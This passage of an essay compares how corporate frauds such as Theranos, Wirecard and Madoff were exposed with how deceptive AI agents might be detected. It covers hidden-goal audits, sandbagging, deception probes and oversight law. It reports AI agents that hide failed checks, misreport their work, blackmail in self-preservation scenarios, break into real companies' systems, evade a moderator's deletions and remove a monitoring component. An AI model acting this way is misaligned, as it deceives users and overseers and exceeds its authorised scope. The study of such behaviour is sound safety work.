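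After 2015, regulators could respond to Volkswagen with tests that carmakers could not predict. Unpredictable tests help less with an AI agent. Volkswagen's program compared a trip with a fixed list of curves, so any unlisted route defeated it, but a model can judge whether a situation it has never seen before is a test. Using real cases is more promising. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that they had taken anonymised conversations from actual use and had a new model write the next reply. The model took these conversations for tests much less often than it did ordinary test scenarios. Only a developer, or someone the developer shares them with, has such conversations.

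### Searching a model for a planted goal

Researchers can test whether investigators could find a hidden goal in a model by planting one and having them look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025 and published it as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed flaws in the scoring, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of scoring well and not just a set of habits. They also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

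Four teams who did not know the goal then had three days to investigate the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. They searched the data, looked at the model's internal workings and tested its behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

That is the most direct evidence on how much different kinds of access help, but it comes from four teams and one model. The teams with full access could read the documents used to plant the goal, whereas a real hidden goal might emerge from ordinary training without any document describing it. The teams also expected to find something, unlike the university's engineers in 2013.

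Later exercises had more trials and lower success rates. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent acting as investigator. A single attempt found the goal 13% of the time, and pooling many attempts raised this to 42%. *AuditBench*, published in 2026, offers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours planted in it, such as a secret political loyalty. The models do not admit the behaviour when asked. *AuditBench* found that an AI investigator did best with tools that put many varied questions to the model, and gained less from tools that examine the model's internals. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted, so any single success rate partly reflects how hard the experimenters made the task.

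Results were worse for deliberate underperformance, the deception that leaves the least trace in a log. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some of which concealed part of their ability in tests. A second team could not reliably identify these by questioning the models or examining their internals. Further training worked better, since a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to make the underperforming models show their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

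### Examining a model's internals

Reading an AI model's weights is the obvious counterpart to reading a car's firmware, but it is harder. Engineers wrote the curves in Volkswagen's firmware for a purpose, and Bosch's documents named each variable, whereas nobody wrote the billions of numbers in an AI model and no manual explains them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, have to figure out for themselves what those numbers do.

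One of their tools is the probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity as it writes whether some condition holds. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3, a model whose weights Meta has published. They set each probe to flag no more than 1% of ordinary conversations, and at that setting the probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers in their test scenarios. They considered this encouraging but not good enough to rely on as a defence.

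A false alarm rate of 1% is a serious problem when deception is rare. Suppose a model writes a million answers a day and 100 of them are deceptive. The probe would flag at least 95 of those, but also about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. An investigator could use the flags to decide which transcripts to read first, but not to justify an accusation.

Unlike firmware, a probe could still provide evidence that a statement was knowingly false. For example, a model might say it checked a file while its internal activity matches the pattern it shows when it writes things it knows to be false. Investigators of companies have to get evidence of knowledge from memos and confessions. However, researchers learn the pattern from staged lies, and a model might process a real lie differently.

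Researchers can partly check their interpretation of a model's internal patterns by changing those patterns. When Anthropic's researchers examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found patterns that seemed to correspond to suspecting a test, and suppressed them. Misbehaviour rose in some of the tests, as the interpretation predicted, which supports it. This method is closer to ordinary measurement than to document review, because the researchers altered one thing and recorded the result.

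Most of this work requires the model's weights, so for closed models only the developer can do it, unless it gives someone else access. Contag and colleagues could download Volkswagen's firmware from a website because mechanics needed it, but nobody needs a closed model's weights to use the model.

### Running the same agent again

Investigators could not repeat the November 2006 meeting with a different engineer speaking, or without the sales target, to find out what had persuaded Supervisor B to decide as he did. They can do something very similar with an AI agent by restoring it to the moment before it acted, with the same instructions and record of events, and letting it continue as many times as they like.

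In the customer records example, suppose investigators return the agent 200 times to the point where the 300 failed checks arrived, and it hides them in 60 runs. They then run it another 200 times with a sentence added to its instructions saying that failed checks are normal and will not count against it, and it hides them in 4. A faulty program would not respond to reassurance, so the difference would show that the falsehood depended on the consequences the agent expected for being honest. That is about as close as one can get to proving intent in a machine.

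Researchers can also test an AI model's apparent motive by running the model repeatedly. In 2025, Uzay Macar, Paul Bogdan and colleagues studied models' reasoning in blackmail scenarios. They regenerated the reasoning many times from particular sentences and found that those about self-preservation had little effect on whether blackmail followed. The models sometimes wrote such sentences, and a reader would naturally take them as the reason for the blackmail. A prosecutor with a memo that mentions a motive cannot make the same check.

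If an agent deceives in 1 run out of 1,000, investigators need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Long tasks make this harder because investigators also have to rebuild everything the agent was working on, including any outside systems it contacted. A careless reconstruction may contain clues that it is not real, and the agent's behaviour in it may be as misleading as the Jetta's on the rollers.

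The experiment also requires the developer to keep the model. OpenAI could still decrypt the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, but the experiment is impossible if a developer deletes a retired model's weights or changes the model without saving the old version. Transcripts would still show what the model did, but investigators would have to argue about why, as they do with a company.

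## Journalists and short sellers

Reporters get nearly all their evidence from other people. They can't search a firm's offices or force it to hand over files, and few of them can test its products. Yet in the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, the media were the first to reveal about 13% of the frauds exposed from outside, and a larger share of the biggest ones. Short sellers were first slightly more often.

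### What a reporter adds

Evidence of a deception is usually spread among people who don't know one another. A technician may have seen a machine fail without knowing what happened to the patients it tested. A doctor may have one patient with a strange result and no reason to suspect the laboratory. A reporter can find both and look for documents that confirm or contradict them. If three former employees describe the same problem and an internal e-mail supports their account, the firm can't easily attribute the allegation to one bitter ex-employee.

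Before publishing, a newspaper normally asks the firm to respond to its claims, partly to be fair and partly to protect itself. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored its doubts, so a paper that checked carefully is hard to sue successfully. But asking also warns the firm, which can then pressure the sources before the story runs. The sources have usually signed confidentiality agreements and lack a newspaper's legal support.

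Publication also puts pressure on officials. An agency can leave a complaint unanswered for a long time if only the complainant knows about it. After a front-page story, legislators, customers and investors ask the agency what it is doing.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, in 2003. She claimed that it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. From 2013, the pharmacy chain Walgreens sold the tests in some of its shops. Investors valued Theranos at $9 billion. The press had helped to build its reputation, and Parloff (2015) admitted in *Are the Wall Street Journal's allegations about Theranos true?* that his own June 2014 cover story for *Fortune* had done so.

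The *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation of Theranos began with a tip from outside the company. Adam Clapper, a pathologist who ran an industry blog, approached the reporter John Carreyrou in early 2015, according to Pulse Nigeria. Clapper could explain why the company's claims were implausible, but he had never seen its laboratory. Carreyrou needed sources who had, and he worked on the story for five months, starting with four former employees, according to IndustryWeek's *Theranos Battles WSJ Allegations of Shaky Science*.

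Sources told Carreyrou that Theranos's own device, the Edison, handled only a small fraction of the company's tests. One former senior employee said the number was 15 as of December 2014. Simply Statistics' *Theranos runs head first into the realities of diagnostic testing* (2015) reprints that passage of the *Journal* story. Theranos ran the rest on ordinary machines from companies such as Siemens. Carreyrou also collected internal e-mails and patients' medical records. He had his own blood tested by both Theranos and a conventional laboratory, and the results differed.

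The most serious allegation for a regulator concerned proficiency testing, in which American laboratories must regularly analyse samples whose contents an outside body already knows and report the results. BioSpace's *Theranos Refutes Scathing Wall Street Journal About its Blood Testing Technology* relays the *Journal's* account that Theranos staff ran such samples on both the company's Edison machines and those it had bought from Siemens. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer, and former employees said that the company then reported only the Siemens results. If so, the official check measured Siemens's equipment while some patients got Edison results, much as Volkswagen's emissions tests had not measured how its cars ran on the road.

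One source was Tyler Shultz, a former employee whose grandfather, former Secretary of State George Shultz, sat on the Theranos board. In 2014 Tyler had complained to New York State's public health laboratory under an assumed name, and then to Holmes under his own name. Neither complaint stopped the testing.

Theranos fought the story for months. David Boies, a prominent lawyer and Theranos board member, spent five hours at the *Journal's* newsroom and returned to meet its editor in chief, according to Vanity Fair (2016). Company lawyers surprised Shultz at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign papers. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs. Holmes also appealed to Rupert Murdoch, who owned the *Journal* through his company and had invested $125 million of his own money in Theranos. He told her he trusted the editors to handle it.

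The *Journal* published its article on 15 October 2015. *Theranos Has Struggled With Blood Tests* (Diagnostics World News, 2015) reported Theranos's response that the *Journal* had chosen to leave out facts proving the company's tests were accurate. Readers could not tell who was right, because the company's evidence was private and most of the *Journal's* sources were anonymous.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, could settle the matter because its inspectors had a right to enter the Theranos laboratory in Newark, California. Erika Cheung, another former employee who had already spoken to Carreyrou, wrote to CMS in September 2015. Inspectors first visited that month, before his article appeared, so the article did not cause the inspection. In a letter quoted by Dark Daily (2016), CMS called the inspection a "recertification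 and complaint survey".

CMS finished the survey on 23 December 2015 and sent its findings to the company on 25 January. It found the laboratory deficient in five areas and judged that the deficiencies in one, haematology, put patients in "immediate jeopardy", meaning that serious injury, harm or death is likely. Only 95 of more than 17,000 American laboratories surveyed had deficiencies of that kind in haematology, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. Walgreens stopped sending samples to Newark.

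CMS published its letter but not the detailed list of problems. When KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, asked for the list, the agency said it could release it once it had approved the company's plan of correction. The *Journal* obtained and published the details. By then the reporter's job had become making public what regulators had already found.

In 2016 Theranos cancelled two years of Edison results, and CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from running one for two years. The company closed in 2018. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the counts concerning patients, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years. The inspection had shown the laboratory was dangerous, but proof of intent came from documents and testimony at trial. Holmes admitted, for example, that she had added drug companies'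 logos to reports those companies had not written.

### How a short seller profits

Theranos was a private company, so nobody could bet against its shares. When a company is listed on a stock exchange, a short seller can borrow 1,000 of its shares, sell them at €100 each, buy them back if the price falls to €60, and return them to the lender. The profit is €40,000, less the cost of borrowing. If the price rises to €190 instead, the loss is €90,000, and the potential loss has no upper limit because the price can keep rising.

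Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they have a reason to spend months studying a company that most people admire. They seem to be good at spotting misconduct. Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou found in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010) that bets against companies that had misstated their accounts rose steadily during the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose more when the misconduct was worse.

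A short seller who wants the price to fall soon has to tell other people, and can profit whether the warning is true or is false but widely believed for a few days. Someone spreading a rumour can buy the shares back before anyone has checked it. A company can therefore respond to an accurate report by asking who paid for it, and the answer will often be embarrassing. The motive is a good reason to check the claims, for example by asking the bank whether an account contains the money, but it does not affect what the check finds.

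### Wirecard

Wirecard, a company near Munich, processed card payments for online merchants. In September 2018 it replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies. Much of its reported profit came from countries where it had no licence of its own and relied on partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Wirecard said these partners handled the payments and that its share of the earnings was in trust accounts.

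Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* began to publish doubts about Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. In February 2016 short sellers using the name Zatarra Research accused the company of helping customers evade gambling laws and launder money. The shares fell by about a quarter, and the German authorities investigated the short sellers for market manipulation. The price then recovered, and anyone who had sold borrowed shares at about €40 would have had to pay about €190 each to buy them back in September 2018. Private investigators followed some of the company's critics.

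Journalists had lacked an insider until they heard about Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office. In 2018 a colleague told Gill that finance staff were inventing transactions, and he helped start an internal investigation. An outside law firm found signs of forged contracts, but Wirecard's senior management took control of the investigation. Gill left under pressure with a large archive of emails, and his mother, who was worried about him, contacted journalists.

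The *Financial Times* published its first story from this material on 30 January 2019, and Singapore's police searched Wirecard's offices nine days later. Reporters then visited Wirecard's partner firms. At one address in the Philippines, they found the home of a retired seaman whose family knew nothing of any payments business. They could discover this without a leaked document, by going to the address.

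Wirecard denied everything, sued the newspaper and claimed that its reporters were working with short sellers. The German financial regulator, BaFin, took that claim seriously. On 18 February 2019 it banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, citing a threat to market confidence. It had never imposed such a ban for a single company before. In April it filed a criminal complaint against several people, including McCrum and his colleague Stefania Palma, for suspected market manipulation. Many investors read the ban as official support for the company.

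The newspaper hired an outside law firm to investigate the charge of collusion, and the firm found no evidence of it. In October 2019 the paper published internal documents listing customers whose payments had supposedly passed through the Dubai partner. When its reporters contacted the customers, many said they had never heard of the partner. The company could not dismiss this as a short seller's opinion, and within a week it appointed the accounting firm KPMG to carry out a special audit.

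KPMG reported on 28 April 2020 that it could not establish whether most of Wirecard's profits from partner firms between 2016 and 2018 were real, or verify about €1 billion in trust accounts, because it had not received the documents it needed. Wirecard had told investors a few days earlier that the auditors had found nothing incriminating. Its shares fell by about a quarter when the report came out.

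Its regular auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* later reported that EY had gone for three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money, and had relied on documents supplied by a trustee and by Wirecard. EY says that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. In June 2020 two Philippine banks told EY that the papers showing €1.9 billion in their accounts were false. The collapse took a week:

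- On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet.
- On 19 June the chief executive, Markus Braun, resigned.
- On 22 June the company conceded that the money probably did not exist.
- On 25 June it filed for insolvency.

Police arrested Braun, who denies the charges, and his trial began in December 2022. The chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, fled through Belarus. Munich prosecutors dropped the case against the two journalists in September 2020.

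Doubts about Wirecard were public for most of the five years between McCrum's first article and the company's insolvency. The short sellers were right that the company was dishonest, though they got some details wrong, and they had neither the documents nor the authority to force an audit. Reporters eventually obtained the documents. The fraud ended when the banks told Wirecard's auditor that the company's accounts did not exist, which they would not have disclosed to reporters or short sellers.

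### When a local newspaper closes

A company might also behave better in ordinary times because it knows a reporter could be watching. Famous investigations and counts of exposed frauds don't capture this effect. Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter tested for it in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022).

Researchers studied American newspaper closures using federal agencies' records of violations and penalties at nearby facilities of listed companies, such as factories and shops. Because newspapers closed at different times in different places, the researchers could compare the change at facilities that had lost their local paper with the change over the same period at facilities that had not. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15%.

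If the facilities in an area had 1,000 recorded violations and $10 million in penalties, these figures would mean 11 more violations and $1.5 million more in penalties. The effect is mostly a higher average penalty per violation, perhaps because the misconduct is more serious or goes on for longer.

Newspapers tend to close where the economy is declining, and struggling factories there may cut corners anyway. The study concluded that neither local economic conditions nor the condition of the companies explained the increase in violations after closures. A harder problem is that the data contain only violations that an agency found. If newspapers also help agencies find violations, some of the misconduct encouraged by a closure would go undetected, and the true increase would be larger than the measured one.

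The closest thing to a later test is *Green Dies in Darkness?* (John Jiang and Jing Kong, 2023), which found that toxic emissions from local plants rose after newspaper closures. This supports the general idea with a different measure, but plants report these emissions themselves, and the finding does not confirm the 15%.

### How the press learned of the Gemini break-ins

On 18 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies in May. This was the first of two stories about AI models the paper published that month that bear on what a reporter could find out about an AI agent.

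The break-ins happened during a test of hacking skills run by Irregular, an Israeli firm that evaluates models for several developers. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and that someone had left internet access open by mistake. In one run the model guessed passwords until it got in. In two others it found credentials in public repositories and used them on other companies' systems.

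In late July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Irregular told Google that Gemini had hacked three companies. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their own models at about the same time, and that those three went public before Google did. Google informed the three victims and the federal authorities but said nothing in public until the *Journal* asked. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google said the model had done no harm and compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws.

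Irregular, not the press, discovered what the agent had done, and by September people at Google, at the three companies and in government knew too. The *Journal* made Google account for seven weeks of silence. That matters, but it exposed a company's decision rather than the agent's actions, and it depended on somebody having already read the records.

The reporters also couldn't check Google's defence. Its head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model stopped each time it realised it had entered a real company's system. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, carried on after suspecting this, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). That difference depends on what each model recognised and when, which only the transcripts could show. Google didn't name the victims or the version of Gemini, so outsiders had little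 to compare its account with.

If the account is right, Gemini did not deceive anyone. It made a mistake about which targets were part of the test and gave up when it noticed.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The second story did concern deception. On 28 September the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe.

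The *Journal's* source was Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who spoke on the record. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported her saying that the model had improved on "model laziness", the habit of giving up on difficult tasks, but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The improvement and the shortcomings may be connected, since a model trained to persist through obstacles may also exceed the limits it is given.

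Here too, the press learned of the deception from someone who already knew about it, but this time she had her employer's permission to talk. OpenAI's own testers had caught it. The public learned that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but not which ones or by how much. That description would fit a model that lies about its work in 2% of tasks or in 20%. Outside researchers could not measure the rate themselves because the company had decided not to sell access to the model.

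That decision was probably the right one, and Jain's openness about it was unusual. But we can learn little from it about what a reporter could have done if OpenAI had preferred to keep quiet. Carreyrou's sources talked against the company's wishes, and Theranos objected strongly enough that Boies spent five hours in the newsroom.

### Where the human sources run out

The reporting on OpenAI's agents and the German wiki was closer to the older pattern. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a site for programmers, and took their findings to Reuters. Reuters then found two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met internal resistance, including from legal advisers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed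 AI breakout*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

Reuters could connect these accounts because the agents had left public traces and some OpenAI employees already knew. If an agent successfully deceives its developer, no employee can tell a reporter about it. Gill, by contrast, had a colleague who knew that staff were inventing transactions.

Reporters can't rely on interviewing the agent to learn what it did. They can question a released model, but the copy that answers usually has no record of what another copy did for someone else. It will often give a fluent explanation anyway, shaped by how the question was worded. Even in the original conversation, an agent's account of its reasons may be inaccurate, so a headline that quotes it as an admission of motive is poorly supported.

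Short sellers would do less to expose deception by an AI agent than they did to expose Wirecard. They can't short a privately held developer, and the share price of a large listed company such as Google may not move when one model misleads some of its users. Developers could also easily dismiss their findings. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so a critic could run it 500 times and publish the worst result, and the developer would accuse short sellers of doing this whether or not they had.

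### Users and third parties as sources

When an AI agent deceives, people outside its developer may see the effects first, as Theranos's patients did. A user can compare the agent's report with the thing it describes, such as a database or a finished piece of code.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, wrote publicly that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database after he had told it to change nothing, and had then told him that the data could not be restored. He restored it himself. News outlets picked up his posts, and Replit's chief executive apologised. Lemkin needed no source inside Replit. But his evidence didn't show whether the agent had hidden the fact that the data could be restored or had wrongly guessed that it couldn't, and a single user's records rarely show this.

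A reporter can build a stronger case by collecting examples from many customers. If an agent told 50 customers with unrelated tasks that a check had passed when the log recorded a failure, chance would be a poor explanation. Reporters are good at this kind of work, which resembles matching patients' records from different clinics. But many of the best records belong to businesses, which may have signed confidentiality terms and may not want their customers to know that an agent misled them.

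Third parties may not know that an AI agent is involved. A moderator of the German wiki began deleting the agents' pages in June, and the agents made backup copies to get round this. The moderator presumably took it for unusually persistent spam. The researchers who explained it in late August were already searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. The three companies that Gemini entered seem to have learned of it from Google, and the Philadelphia police filed the false murder tip sent to them as spam.

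## What regulators did with the warnings

Many of the deceptions described so far continued for years after someone outside the firm raised an alarm. A warning can end a deception only if the person who receives it takes it seriously enough to check it against something the firm doesn't control. The SEC, the American securities regulator, failed to do this for 16 years while Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, stole billions of dollars from his clients.

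### Six complaints about Madoff

Madoff had chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange and ran a well-known share-trading firm. He also managed other people's money, much less publicly. He told these clients that he bought shares in large companies and limited the risk with options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price). In reality he was running a Ponzi scheme. He invented the profits on clients' statements and paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits.

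After Madoff's fraud came out in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed it. His staff searched about 3.7 million e-mails and questioned 122 people. His August 2009 report, which he summarised for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992.

The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, who worked at an investment firm in Boston. He said that a chart of Madoff's results had convinced him within five minutes, according to LA Free Press (2009). The chart rose in an almost straight line, although the shares Madoff claimed to own went up and down with the market. The options he claimed to use were another clue. If a manager says he has protected $10 billion of shares with options, but the exchange trades only enough of them to cover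 $1 billion, he either bought the rest privately from someone or is lying. Professional investors who looked into Madoff could find no sign of anyone who had sold him options privately.

Markopolos sent his analysis to the SEC in May 2000 and again in 2001. Kotz dates the second version to March, while Markopolos, in testimony reprinted by Brokers Advocate (2009), puts it around October. In October 2005 he sent a much longer version titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". It listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Only a few officials knew he had written it, because he feared for his family's safety.

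The other complaints also raised doubts about Madoff. In 1992 the SEC learned of an investment company that promised "100%" safe returns and placed all its clients' money with him. A hedge fund manager wrote in May 2003 that nobody else could reproduce Madoff's results. In April 2004 SEC examiners found e-mails in which another firm's employees worked out, step by step, why he must be misrepresenting his options trading. An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million complained in October 2005. A "concerned citizen" complained in December 2006 and wrote again in March 2008 to add that Madoff kept two sets of records. Two reputable publications had also questioned his returns in 2001.

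### What the SEC checked

The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps the central record of who holds American shares. An examiner who doubted that Madoff owned the shares on his clients' statements could have asked DTC how many he had. Kotz's outside experts considered this kind of independent check the most critical step in examining a suspected Ponzi scheme. The SEC never completed such a check in its three examinations and two investigations connected with Madoff's investment business.

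The SEC came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud in 1992. It suspected that a company promising safe returns was a Ponzi scheme, and made sure the company's customers got their money back. The money came from Madoff, but the SEC did not consider that he might have taken it from his other clients. Examiners looked at Depository Trust Company (DTC) records, but they got them from Madoff rather than from DTC.

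In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one team that he had already given the same information to the other. Both teams focused on front-running, or trading for oneself ahead of a client's order. One drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body, the NASD, for independent trading data, but didn't send it because it decided that reviewing the data would take too long. In the other examination, an assistant director contacted a financial institution that Madoff said handled his trades, and it reported no activity in his account for the period. The assistant director did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the institution's reply.

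The last investigation, opened in 2006, followed Markopolos's third submission. Staff spent most of it on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether investors had received adequate disclosures. They asked the NASD whether he had held options on a particular date, learned that he had held none, and did not follow up. They also turned down Markopolos's offers of further evidence. Madoff had to register in 2006, but the unit that examines investment advisers never examined him afterwards.

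Kotz found no bribery and no interference by senior officials. One SEC official had a relationship with Madoff's niece, whom he later married, but Kotz found no evidence that it influenced the examinations. The examiners were inexperienced, and they repeatedly caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations. The Washington Times (2009) quoted Kotz calling them "too trusting" of a powerful man and reported that supervisors gave them too little support when they had doubts.

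In the SEC's defence, Markopolos had no document from inside the firm. He argued that Madoff's results were impossible, and officials have reason to hesitate before accusing a prominent man based on a chart. But they could have written to DTC without accusing anyone, and the complaints described what to look for. Private firms with no legal power to demand information had seen the same warning signs and chosen not to invest with Madoff.

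The examinations also made the fraud easier to sustain. Madoff mentioned them to hesitant investors, who were reassured because the SEC had found nothing.

The financial crisis ended the scheme in late 2008, when clients asked to withdraw more money than Madoff had. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities, and federal agents arrested him on 11 December. A judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison. Time reported that Markopolos estimated the fraud at $3 billion to $7 billion in 2000 and about $50 billion by the end. The larger figure includes fictitious profits, but by his estimate the scheme grew several times over after his first warning.

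Kotz considered recommending that the SEC record who rejected each complaint and why, have people who understood the subject review complaints, and check a sample of trades with an independent body whenever someone alleged fraud.

### Delays from warning to finding

The table compares Madoff with the main cases from the earlier sections. The start dates are the earliest that the evidence supports. The official finding is the first time a regulator, prosecutor, court or inquiry publicly acted on the deception or found that it had happened. For Wirecard, the table uses the company's own admission, which came before any official finding.

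| Case | Concealment began | First outside warning | Official finding | Delay after warning | Channel that gave the warning | Channel that gave proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco and cancer | About 1953 | By 1954 | 1998 to 2006 | 44 to 52 years | Outside researchers | Leaked papers and lawsuits |
| Madoff | By 1992 | 1992 | December 2008 | 16 years | Complaints from investors and analysts | His own confession |
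| Takata airbags | About 2000 | 2004 | 2017 | 13 years | Accident | Company records |
| Grenfell cladding and insulation | By 2014 | June 2017 | September 2024 | 7 years | Accident | Public inquiry |
| Wirecard | Unclear | April 2015 | June 2020 | 5 years | Journalist | Leaked documents, then the banks |
| Ranbaxy | About 2000 | August 2005 | February 2009 | 3.5 years | Employee | Inspections and company records |
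| DuPont and PFOA | 1980s | March 2001 | 2004 | 3 years | Lawsuit | Lawsuit |
| General Motors switch | Spring 2012 | By April 2013 | 2015 | About 2 years | Lawsuit | Company records |
| Boeing 737 MAX | January 2017 | October 2018 | January 2021 | 2 years 2 months | Accident | Employee messages |
| Theranos | By 2014 | 2014 | January 2016 | 1 to 2 years | Employee | Documents and trial testimony |
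| Volkswagen | 2006 | May 2014 | September 2015 | 1 year 4 months | Outside researchers | Employee's admission, then company documents |

The median delay between warning and finding in the table is three and a half years. The typical delay is probably longer, because the table can't include warnings that never led to a finding. The DuPont case is the only one in which the same channel supplied both the warning and the proof.

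Regulators can establish deception and stop the harm at different times. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX long before anyone charged Boeing, but the FDA kept approving Ranbaxy's drugs after Thakur's warning.

### What shortened and lengthened the delays

Regulators moved fastest when they could withhold something until the firm explained itself, as the EPA and California did with Volkswagen's 2016 diesels.

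In the Ranbaxy case, the FDA at first required proof of fraud before it would reverse an approval. Not until 2009 did it make the company prove that one plant's data were genuine. By then the agency had much more evidence, but it had also moved the burden of proof to the company, which had the data.

It also mattered whom the whistleblower told. Tyler Shultz complained about Theranos to a state laboratory, and nothing came of it. Erika Cheung complained to a federal regulator whose inspectors had the right to enter the company's laboratory and knew how a laboratory should work.

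The SEC could have demanded Madoff's trading records at any time, but its trust in his firm caused much of the delay. Trust also caused much of the delay in California, which took Audi's word about its larger diesels, and in Germany, where the financial regulator filed a complaint against the journalists who had questioned Wirecard.

A shortage of technical staff made this worse. An examiner who doesn't understand options can't tell a plausible answer about them from an absurd one, so they have little choice but to trust the person answering. Teams within the same agency also failed to share what they knew. The two SEC teams could have compared what Madoff had told them, and the FAA's pilot-training group did not know what some of the agency's test staff knew about Boeing's software.

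### Who would hear about a deceptive AI agent

The developer would usually get the first warning, from its own monitoring, a customer or an outside researcher. Several public bodies can now receive such warnings too. California's SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from developers and the public, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, assigns this role to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315, which was signed on 6 July 2026 and also takes effect in January 2027, assigns it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. In the European Union, warnings about the most powerful general-purpose models go to the AI Office, part of the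 European Commission.

The American offices have weaker powers than the EPA has over a carmaker. No American authority has to approve an AI model before its release, so none can withhold approval until the developer explains what its agent did. They rely on fines. In Illinois the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and nobody else can sue under the act. The heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest fine would be less than 0.6% of such a company's annual revenue. The fine would also be for the developer's own violation, such as failing to report or making a false statement, and not for the agent's deception.

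The AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.

### When deception counts as an incident

If an AI agent deceives the people overseeing it but causes no harm, Illinois and California treat this as a critical safety incident only if the model was subverting its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. New York's amended act uses closely matching definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

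The agent that hid 300 failed checks in a customer database would not meet these conditions. It deceived the customer's staff but did not interfere with the developer's monitoring, and lost customer records are not a catastrophe on this scale. The OpenAI agent that removed a monitoring component and denied it comes much closer. Reporting it would still depend on whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first.

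Deliberate underperformance in a test of dangerous abilities is a harder case. Although it happens during a test, the exemption probably does not cover it, because the test is meant to measure ability and not to provoke deception. A model that conceals a dangerous ability also makes a catastrophe more likely, since its developer may release it with weak safeguards. On that reading, the developer would have to report the underperformance even if no one was harmed. No court has yet interpreted the wording.

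In Illinois, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. A developer that never reads its transcripts may never learn enough to have to report, so developers that monitor carefully take on more reporting duties.

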